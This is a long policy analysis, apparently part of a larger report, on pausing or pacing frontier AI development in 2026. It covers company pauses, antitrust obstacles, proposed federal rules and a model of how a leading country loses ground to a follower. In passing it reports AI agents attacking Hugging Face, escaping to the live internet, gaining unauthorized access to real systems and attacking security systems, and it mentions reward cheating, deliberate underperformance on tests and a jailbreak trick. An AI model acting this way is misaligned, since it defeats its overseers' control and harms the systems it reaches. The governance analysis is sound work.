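A company can keep adding compute during a slowdown only if investors continue to pay for it. Axios reported that by July 2026 roughly 40 per cent of the US stock market depended on expectations about AI, and called the construction of AI infrastructure the most expensive bet of its kind in history. Fortune (2026) reported in June that three of the main companies were heading for stock market listings, and said this made even a coordinated pause unlikely. Anthropic had filed confidential paperwork for a listing a week earlier and was valued at $965 billion. Investors who pay that much are counting on rapid growth, and a company that announced an open-ended stop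 would probably find it harder to finance its next data centre.

Long contracts for chips and electricity add to the pressure not to slow down, since the company has to pay whether or not it is training models. It can still use the chips to serve customers or do safety research, so these contracts are a stronger argument against stopping everything than against pausing training. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI kept working on products for customers during its pause in August. Investors may also want caution, because an attack by a company's own AI agents can lead to lawsuits and drive customers away.

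### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause alone

Anthropic once promised to accept these drawbacks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it intends to have as its models become more capable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026.

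Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, since the risk of catastrophe depends on what all frontier companies do. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense when competitors were "blazing ahead".

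In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments and would rely on arguments that it considered reasonable. Readers discussing the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong also disagreed about how firm the old pledge had been. One pointed out that an early description of such commitments discussed escape clauses and presented government policy as the main way to achieve its aims. Another granted the point but quoted a passage from the same text that promised delay "if needed", without making this depend on other companies.

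By June, Anthropic was making a more modest claim. Its report *When AI builds itself*, on how AI is speeding up the company's own research, said that one laboratory could pause immediately but would accomplish much less than several pausing together. According to the passage that Dawn quotes, a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation that is missing. The front-runner would change only if the leading company paused for longer than its rivals needed to catch up.

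Gan's results support the June claim better than the February one. In the model, one company slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule, but it still makes a catastrophe less likely. Its pause could make the world less safe only if something Gan leaves out outweighed this benefit. The companies in Gan's model are all equally dangerous, whereas a real company that paused might hand the lead to a more reckless one. A careful company might also need access to the most capable models to produce safety research that protects everyone. Both possibilities are plausible, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing that the world is safer if it stays in the race.

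### What companies paused in 2026

Within months of dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused parts of its work anyway, and so did OpenAI. Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for completing them. The tasks and the simulated systems around them are called environments. The table draws on Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

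| Company | Start | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April | All changes to its reinforcement learning environments | About a month |
| OpenAI | After the July attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | After the July attack | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | After incidents it disclosed on 30 July | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Several weeks |
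| Anthropic | After the same incidents | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, with some still on hold on 31 August |
| OpenAI | About 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |

OpenAI paused training in September after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and announced on 23 October that training had resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

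In each of these pauses, the company stopped particular activities until it had fixed particular weaknesses, and then continued. OpenAI also delayed parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra, its next major model, because it could carry out cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this was the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model for that reason. But Astra came out on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), six days after OpenAI restarted its large training run for later versions. By Gan's figures, arriving two weeks late lowers a company's chance of winning the prize by less than one percentage point, a far smaller sacrifice than the slowdowns in Gan's model, which last for the whole takeoff period.

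Even so, the repairs delayed work and took substantial compute and staff time. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute needed to run the models it covers. In August, with some Astra training under way again, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of safety and alignment research, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", Forkast reported. During a security drive that began in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training for safety work, and product teams stopped developing most new features until they met set targets, which most had done by early summer.

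The pauses uncovered faults. Anthropic flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of its environments during the April freeze, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating. While OpenAI's training was on hold in September, it had teams of AI agents attack its research systems. The agents found unknown flaws that let them break out and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired these flaws before resuming training. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. In October they said they had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

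It is less clear whether the pauses made the models themselves safer. OpenAI built a test in which a model could attack nearby security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56 per cent of runs without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI ran the test itself. It also credited the improvement to several long-running projects, so a two-week pause can explain little of it.

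### What rivals did in the same weeks

Other companies had strong models on the market when Astra appeared. Astra scored 61 at launch on the Intelligence Index, a combined measure from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, as Willison noted. It also trailed Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had just released. Astra did better on other measures, including cybersecurity tests and the cost of completing coding tasks.

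This sequence cannot show that the pause set OpenAI back. Frontier models take months to develop, so Anthropic and Meta must have done most of the work on theirs before OpenAI paused. Anthropic was also holding back some of its training in August, so OpenAI was not the only company slowing down. And Astra's score was the same as that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that its position on the index depended more on what the index measures than on a few weeks of delay. There is no public information about when OpenAI would otherwise have released Astra, how good it would have been, or whether OpenAI's rivals changed their plans in response, all of which we would need to know to judge the effect of the pause.

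### What a company gains by acting alone

The strongest reason for a company to stop alone is a fault in its own model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's, and repairing the weakness that let them escape prevents another such attack whatever Anthropic or Meta does. OpenAI would also bear much of the blame for a second attack, so it has more to gain from a repair than from a general slowdown whose benefits it shares with everyone. In September OpenAI said it would slow or stop the development or deployment of any system it could not sufficiently safeguard. That promise does not depend on what rivals do, although OpenAI decides when the risk is unacceptable.

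A company can also help others by explaining what went wrong. Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted it to investigate its own tests in July. It found that its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems in three incidents, and it paused some of its own work. OpenAI's September tests also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool widely used on the web, and its maintainers published corrected versions after OpenAI told them. In both cases others benefited because OpenAI shared what it had found, so a company that pauses in secret gives up much of the benefit.

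One company's example can lead to rules, though slowly. According to thezvi, Anthropic's original safety policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones, and lawmakers then built the idea into California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. This is some evidence that a voluntary commitment can spread, though the practice that spread here was writing a safety policy. thezvi called government action painfully slow at best, and by then Anthropic had abandoned its own pledge to pause.

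A company that wants to do more than make repairs, but fears losing its place, can offer to slow down if others do. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Lawfare. Such an offer doesn't require the company to slow down until rivals accept it, and in a stag hunt it gives them some of the assurance they need. But an expectation is weaker than a commitment, and companies have no agreed way to verify one another's pace. The day before, OpenAI had taken a different position, saying that decisions about the pace of AI should not belong to "any one lab, company, or special interest group", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules.

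## Slowing all the companies in one country

When one company slows down alone, its domestic rivals keep going. A slowdown that binds the whole national industry removes that problem. In Gan's model, the safety benefit needed to justify a month of delay falls from 8.3 to 0.25 per cent when all three companies wait. Companies can try to arrange this through pledges or an agreement, or a government can impose a rule.

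### Four routes

| Route | Whom it binds | What happens to a company that breaks ranks | Antitrust risk in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel pledges | Each company that chooses to make one | Criticism | Low, if each company decides alone |
| Pledges conditional on rivals' pledges | Companies whose conditions hold | Its rivals are free to speed up again | Moderate |
| Agreement among companies | The parties | It owes whatever the contract provides for, if a court will enforce it | High |
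| Government rule | Every company in the class the law defines | Fines or court orders | Very low |

Altman's promise to admit outside evaluators on Anthropic's terms was a parallel pledge. A company that withdraws such a pledge faces little more than bad publicity, as Anthropic found when it dropped its promise to pause even if other companies did not.

How well conditional pledges work depends a lot on how many rivals each company requires to slow down too. Suppose there are five companies. Three would slow down if at least two others did, the fourth would if at least three others did, and the fifth never would. The first three can start together and the fourth can then join them, leaving only the fifth free to continue. If the first four had each required all the others to slow down, the fifth company's refusal would keep everyone at full speed. Anthropic's own condition is demanding.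 According to Felstead, the company thinks a meaningful pause needs several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, so pledges from American companies alone would not be enough.

The companies can sign an agreement that sets out how they will check each other and what any company that breaks it must pay. But American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract that violates antitrust law, so a company sued for speeding up could argue that the agreement was illegal.

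A government rule also binds companies that would never have agreed to slow down. For this reason, Amodei called regulating all US frontier companies the most effective way to pace AI development, in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. Regulation is also the surest way to create the penalty needed in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company would otherwise gain by not slowing down.

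### When biologists paused their own research

Scientists once held back a whole field without a law. In July 1974, eleven molecular biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter about recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They asked colleagues around the world to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The signatories could not punish anyone, but laboratories generally observed the moratorium.

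The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments ended in February 1975 at a conference at Asilomar in California. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the danger, while a few experiments should stay off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of American biology research, issued guidelines based on these recommendations. A laboratory that ignored them could lose its federal funding.

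Biologists gave up much less under the moratorium than AI companies would in a slowdown. It lasted about seven months, and most research in the field could continue. Berg pointed out in *Nature* in 2008 that most of the scientists had worked in public institutions, where they could speak freely, whereas many of their successors worked for companies. Frontier companies that wait may lose customers and investors, while the biologists who waited might have lost credit for a discovery. Research grants also gave the US government leverage over biologists that it does not have over frontier companies, and even the 1976 guidelines did not bind privately funded laboratories. Asilomar is therefore a better precedent for postponing a few dangerous experiments, such as letting AI systems design their successors unsupervised, than for limiting the speed of a whole industry.

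### Why competition law stands in the way

American AI companies that agreed on a moratorium could be sued under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A court would have to decide whether there was an agreement, whether it was of a kind that is always illegal, and, if not, whether safety could justify it.

Felstead sees little legal danger if each company decides for itself to pause, even under public pressure, because there is then no agreement. It is harder to tell whether companies have made an agreement when they answer one another in public. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (under the name SpaceXAI) in a federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat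 Amodei's September essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They argue that by discussing a waiver, the companies showed they knew they were coordinating. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel behaviour alone is not enough to support such a claim, which may help the companies. But three days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Conditional pledges carry a further risk because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Department of Justice, can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, over remarks about prices its chief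 executive made on a call with investors.

If a court finds an agreement, it next considers what the companies agreed to do. Courts usually treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal *per se*, without considering the reasons for them. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. On its face, a formal pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products, so Felstead thinks it could be treated as illegal *per se*.

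*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that companies pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and it includes a version that is easier to defend in court. In that version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and tells the companies when to pause. One company's failed test would still stop its rivals' work. Felstead notes that the features that would make a pause hold, such as verification and consequences for defectors, would also prove to a court that the companies had an agreement.

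Safety might not justify the agreement even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people who never bought the product, but a company would have to go through years of litigation to find out, and would risk paying three times the damages. Its lawyers might therefore advise against an agreement that would have been legal.

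An agreement on safety standards is easier to defend in court than an agreement to slow down. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, contrasts an agreement to slow capability development together with one to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. The checkpoints Amodei has in mind fall between the two. For example, a model that can carry out cyberattacks on its own would have to pass certain tests before further development. A company that passed quickly could continue without a long delay. But if rivals jointly wrote a test that took everyone a year to pass, a court could reasonably ask whether the agreement was meant to ensure safety or to slow development.

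European law also bans agreements that restrict competition. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly mentions those that limit production or technical development. Companies can defend an agreement by showing that it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and does not eliminate it. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Article 101 also applies to American companies whose agreements affect European markets, so an exemption from the US Congress would not protect them from European law.

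### Review letters, exemptions and mandates

The American government could reduce the antitrust risk for companies that agree to slow down in two ways. The Department of Justice can issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. This is quicker but weaker than an exemption passed by Congress, because consumers and state attorneys general are not bound by the letter and could still sue. An exemption could block private lawsuits as well, but it would only permit companies to slow down, so a company that preferred to race could still do so.

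Congress could also require companies to slow down. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but also the least likely in the near term. An existing law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, makes courts apply the rule of reason to joint research and standards bodies, though Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for a pacing agreement.

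Amodei asked for government support for the second step of his plan, coordination among companies in democratic countries, mentioning mediation or antitrust waivers in a footnote. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reported that Altman welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption before addressing safety. The two positions are compatible, since a company can improve its own safeguards without agreeing with anyone on how fast to develop AI.

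Some senators had already tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Semafor). By October, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson called the request "moat-digging"; he thought companies asking for both regulation and an exemption might be trying to keep competitors out.

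Aidan Gomez, who leads the Canadian AI company Cohere, also objected, saying that a small group of commercially aligned companies must not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. In a joint comment on federal guidance, the attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia opposed exceptions for particular industries, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*.

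New antitrust guidance looks more likely than an exemption. The Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their general guidance on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and began collecting comments on a replacement in February 2026. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the Department of Justice was considering an update and that its antitrust head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet with any frontier lab that had a concern. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts asked in November opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance, and that several suggested review letters.

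Former officials such as Jonathan Kanter, who once ran the same antitrust division, say that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption. That is probably true of most safety work. The agencies' 2014 statement on sharing information about cyberattacks, which Woodward mentioned as an example, covers technical warnings and defences, so a company already has a reasonable legal path to warn its rivals about a flaw. But as Mondaq points out, the statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, so they still lack a reasonable legal path to agree on a limit to their pace.

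### Four rules a government could impose

The AI Futures Project set out four kinds of federal rule in *How to pace the US frontier*, the source of Gan's starting figures. The project assumes that the federal government would enforce these rules, but thinks state governments or the companies themselves could enforce some of them.

| Rule | What it limits | Who checks | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
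| Temporary pause | All compute must go to running models for outside customers | Auditors inside the company | Companies stockpile training data for later, and engineers keep making models cheaper to run |
| Compute minimums | For example, at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Auditors inside the company, with regular tests of its most capable models | Companies train on data that customers generate, or make models do badly on tests |
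| Age limit | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Auditors who examine how the company uses its models | Auditors struggle to define AI research, and exceptions for safety work invite abuse |
| Risk limit | The estimated existential risk each company creates, for example 1% a month | Several outside assessors, whose estimates the government averages | Assessors are wrong or give in to pressure, or the government uses them to punish a company |

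The AI Futures Project would start with the simplest rule, a pause, which it believes the government could order with almost no preparation. The pause would only be a stopgap until one of the more demanding rules, either the compute minimums or the age limit, was ready.

The compute minimums leave 5 per cent for capability research. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research will produce capability gains worth about another 5 per cent, because the two kinds of research overlap. In Gan's model, limiting three companies to 10 per cent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 52 per cent, although Gan's companies devote far less to safety.

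Auditors could not easily tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the results and almost all the code. A company that used its safety allocation to improve its products would then be paying for work that every competitor could use. The same mechanism explains Gan's result about publishing everything, but here it applies to a quarter of the compute. Researchers might avoid using the company's best methods in their safety experiments if that meant revealing them, so the AI Futures Project would start with a minimum safety allocation of about 5 per cent and allow some redactions.

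Compared with the compute minimums, the age limit allows faster progress early on and slower progress later. The AI Futures Project considers time late in the takeoff more valuable, but a fixed limit on compute adds most of its extra months while models are still fairly weak. The age limit also has the most effect if AI speeds up research dramatically, so people who doubt this will happen have less reason to oppose it.

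The risk limit is the AI Futures Project's preferred rule in the long run, because it rewards any measure that makes a model safer, including measures that do not slow development. But a monthly limit does not cap the total risk. If three companies each create a 1 per cent risk every month, the combined risk reaches 40 per cent after 17 months and 60 per cent after 30. A longer takeoff would therefore need a stricter monthly limit, or the slowdown could increase the total danger. No one yet has a reliable way to tell a 1 per cent risk from a 3 per cent one. A compute limit is cruder, but inspectors can tell whether a company has broken it.

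Everyone at the AI Futures Project agrees that strict limits should apply by the time AI can fully automate coding. Team members' median forecasts for that fall between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to impose strict limits today, but all favour testing moderate ones now so that regulators gain experience.

### Preparing without committing

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends a more cautious approach in *Preparing for AI research automation* (2026). Experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. If a company crossed one of these thresholds, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff to safety research, defences for society or products for customers. This resembles the compute minimums, but it relies on incentives and begins only when a company crosses a threshold.

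The Institute for Progress does not think that current automation justifies slowing all the companies in a country. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested that AI research could be fully automated by 2028, while a simple forecast by METR predicts that AI will do more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. It is also unclear how much automation has sped up progress so far. Anthropic's own tests suggest that its Mythos models are improving along a faster trend, but independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

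Because of this uncertainty, the Institute for Progress looks for measures that would be worthwhile even if the danger turned out to be small. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, to draft guidelines that include thresholds for unacceptable risk. It also wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. Neither measure would slow a company down at first. The guidelines would not be binding, but they would be useful as a plan prepared in advance.

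The two approaches can work together, since the limits that the AI Futures Project proposes need regulators who can measure capabilities and inspect companies. The main disagreement is about how much warning there will be. A government can prepare first and set limits later if dangerous automation arrives gradually, but if it arrives within months, a government that can't enforce its guidelines may have to ask companies to slow down voluntarily.

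### The White House Accord

At the federal government's request, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

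The accord has no legal force, although NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". It includes no penalty for a company that breaks its promises and no limit on the speed of training or release, so a company could keep every commitment and still train and release models as fast as before. In effect, the companies signed parallel pledges on the same day. The accord's auditors could be useful if the government later set a speed limit, because they would already know the companies they had to inspect.

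The list of signatories is also incomplete. The Institute for Progress names seven leading American AI companies, and two of them, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, are not among the six signatories. Nvidia signed, but its main business is selling chips to the others.

### Which companies a rule should cover

A law can cover companies that refuse to sign a voluntary agreement, but it has to specify which companies it covers. California's SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A revenue threshold spares small companies the paperwork, but it also exempts a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything.

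A threshold based on training compute becomes less useful as methods improve. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by two thirds every year, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, three times the Californian threshold, could be matched two years from now with a third of the threshold. Smaller developers can also save compute by training on the outputs of stronger models, a method called distillation. A regulator could use a capability test instead, but would then have to test models from companies that might not be covered, and those companies would have a reason to make their models do badly on the test.

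The threshold also determines which companies the rule burdens. The American Conservative argues that heavy regulation would stifle new companies while established ones could afford it. Exempting small developers answers much of this objection, but could let them catch up while the leaders wait. A sensible compromise would be to exempt them from most of the paperwork but still require them to report large training runs, so that regulators could extend the limit to any company that came close to the frontier.

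Open-weight developers, which publish their trained models for anyone to run and modify, need separate treatment. A limit on training can apply to them as it does to any other company. A requirement to use 70 per cent of compute for outside customers makes less sense, because many of their users run the models on their own computers. If a law exempted open-weight developers altogether, others could build on their newest models during the slowdown, and no later law could recall the copies.

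States can act while Congress does not, but their current laws do little to slow AI companies. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier companies to publish their safety frameworks, but the Institute for Progress notes that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving internal models. It would also require them to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

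A state could in principle go further and limit how fast any company that sells models there develops AI. A company would then have to slow down or stop selling in that state, and few could afford to lose their customers in California. But if several states set different limits, companies would face conflicting rules, and a company might move its most sensitive research elsewhere. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Amodei and two other industry leaders want a single American system that covers only the most powerful models.

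### Spending the lead too early

A rule that covers only the leading laboratories could also shrink their lead over followers. That lead is the time they can spend on safety before someone less careful overtakes them. If they use it up while models are still fairly harmless, they will have none left when caution matters most.

Suppose the leaders are six months ahead of a company that the rule does not cover, and that this company keeps its usual pace. If the leaders stop, their lead lasts six months. At half speed it lasts a year, and at 80 per cent of full speed it lasts two and a half years. If most of the danger comes near the end of the takeoff, as Gan assumes, leaders who stopped for six months at the beginning would have used up their lead by then. They could not slow down again without falling behind, unless the rule now covered the follower too.

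This argument is weaker if the followers depend on the leaders. A company that distils its rivals' models or copies their published methods will slow down when those rivals do, so the leaders lose less of their lead than calculated. The AI Futures Project adds that time spent improving security can protect a lead, because a laboratory that advances quickly with poor security may have its best model stolen.

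Waiting for the perfect moment is also risky, because by the time everyone agrees that AI has automated coding, companies may already have passed a more dangerous milestone, or the government may have changed its mind. Light limits early on use up little of the country's lead and give regulators practice, while the strictest limits can wait until models approach full automation of AI research. Domestic companies that trail the leaders need not benefit from either set of limits, because a legislature can extend the limits to them as they approach the frontier, but it cannot extend them to companies abroad.

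## Working out how long one country can slow while others continue

A country whose companies are six months ahead can stop for longer than six months without losing its lead, because part of a follower's progress comes from diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods and results. Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones and use algorithms that American researchers discovered. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies would gradually run out of things to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much time this gives the leader.

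### How long a leader can stop

Suppose the leading country stops and the follower continues. The follower's own research advances at speed *a*, and diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is *G*₀ when the leader stops, the ratio of copied progress to the follower's own progress at that moment is *u* = δ*G*₀/*a*. The catch-up time in months, *T*\*, is then:

*T*\* = ln(1 + *u*)/δ

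Here ln is the natural logarithm. A follower that kept pace before the halt moved at *a* + δ*G*₀ a month, so the lead was *G*₀/(*a* + δ*G*₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lead gives (1 + *u*)ln(1 + *u*)/*u*. This ratio is 1 if the follower copies nothing, and it rises as copying makes up more of the follower's progress.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Gan uses six months for the lead and twelve for the catch-up time. The catch-up time is then twice the lead, which requires a *u* of about 3.9, so copying must account for about 80 per cent of the follower's progress and its own research for the rest. The value of δ is 13.3 per cent a month, since ln(4.9)/0.133 is about 12, the catch-up time in months.

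The table shows this example month by month. It measures capability in months of the leader's normal progress, so the gap starts at 6 and the follower's pace starts at 1.

| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap | Follower's progress per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 |

The follower takes as long to close the last third of the gap as the first two thirds, because by then it depends mostly on its own research.

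The 80 per cent figure is inferred from the two estimates. Nobody has measured it, and it changes a lot with the lead. If the catch-up time is 12 months, a lead of four months implies that diffusion supplies 94 per cent of the follower's progress, and a lead of eight months implies 58 per cent. In Gan's fuller model, compute keeps growing and better AI models speed up research. A follower six months behind then catches up in 12 months if it gets 81 per cent of its progress from diffusion, in 9.1 months if it gets 61 per cent, and in six months if it gets none.

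### Slowing without stopping

A leader that slows down still gives the follower something to copy, but it also keeps advancing. If the leader advances at a steady speed ν, the gap moves towards (ν − *a*)/δ, where *a* is the speed of the follower's own research. If ν is at least *a*, the follower never overtakes the leader. If ν is less than *a*, the follower eventually overtakes the leader, unless the leader finishes first.

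In the example, the United States could slow to a fifth of its normal speed and stay ahead indefinitely. At a tenth, China would overtake it after about 16 months. A slowdown that kept the United States ahead could still leave it more vulnerable to its rival. At half speed, the gap would shrink towards 2.2 months and the catch-up time towards about seven months, so the United States would have less time to stop completely if it later discovered a serious danger.

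In Gan's fuller model, the leader normally uses half of its compute for capability research, but about 0.86 per cent is enough to keep the lead. This small share is enough because the follower's research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace at the same capability, and quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. But the common rule that was best for three companies without foreign rivals gave research only 0.06 per cent of compute, and at that share the follower would overtake after 13.6 months. An industry with a foreign rival therefore cannot adopt the 69-month takeoff period that looked best without one and still keep its lead.

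A leader would want to go faster than the minimum needed to keep its lead. At 0.85 per cent, just enough to finish first, the takeoff period lasts 47 months and the probability of a catastrophe somewhere in the world is 72 per cent, mostly because of the follower. Among constant shares that keep the lead and leave safety research at its usual 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent gives the lowest probability, 57 per cent.

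### Pausing alone and pausing together

For a leading country and a follower six months behind it, Gan puts the global probability of catastrophe at 80 per cent if both race. The probability falls to 29 per cent if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and to 27 per cent if both do. In this comparison, a country that pauses keeps doing safety research, and the leader moves the compute it would have used for capability research to that research.

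The follower's participation makes little difference over one year because the leader causes most of the danger. When both race, the leader's models account for 67 of the 80 percentage points. How the leader uses the time matters much more. If it used all its compute to serve customers during the 12 months and did no safety research, the probability would fall only to 71 per cent.

The case for an agreement depends on the benefit of pausing for a second year. The leader cannot pause alone for longer than 12 months without the follower overtaking it, whereas a mutual pause of 24 months lowers the probability of catastrophe to 7 per cent. An agreement is also worth more if the takeoff is slow, because when a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the best one-sided pause still leaves a 49 per cent chance of catastrophe.

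All these figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes its takeoff, for example because that country uses its AI to protect the world from the other's models. Gan says this is an assumption, not a result. If the follower remains dangerous until it completes its own takeoff, the probability is 99 per cent when both countries race and 94 per cent when the leader pauses for a year. Even with a 24-month mutual pause, it is 79 per cent instead of 7 per cent.

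The follower is so dangerous in this version partly because Gan assumes it learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the follower learned equally fast, a one-sided pause would lower the probability to 62 per cent. If it still learned at the slower rate but also adopted half of the leader's safety discoveries, the probability would be 47 per cent. A leader that cannot count on removing the danger from its rival should therefore share its safety research, even while trying to stay ahead.

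Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of last year. In an American government test that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures concern publication and misuse, so they do not show how fast either country is learning to control its models.

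### Domestic rules that raise the global danger

A rule that makes American companies safer can make the world more dangerous if China keeps racing. Gan tests versions of the domestic rules that the AI Futures Project proposed. In the table, the danger from each country is the probability that its models cause the first catastrophe. The figures are rounded, so some rows do not add up exactly.

| Rule in the leading country | Danger from the leader | Danger from the follower | Global probability | Global probability if the first finish does not end the danger |
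|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 13% | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 19% | 10% | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 11% | 31% | 41% | 86% |
| 25% for safety, taken from customers' share | 41% | 16% | 57% | 99% |
| Age limit on models that help with research | 51% | 36% | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly risk limit | 49% | 47% | 97% | 99% |

Without a foreign rival, the risk limit would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent, and the age limit would lower it to 68. With a rival, both limits raise it. They slow the leader mainly towards the end of the takeoff, when models are most dangerous, and the follower then nearly catches up. For months, the world has two sets of very dangerous models, one of them under no restraint. Fixed limits on compute avoid this because they spread the delay over the whole takeoff.

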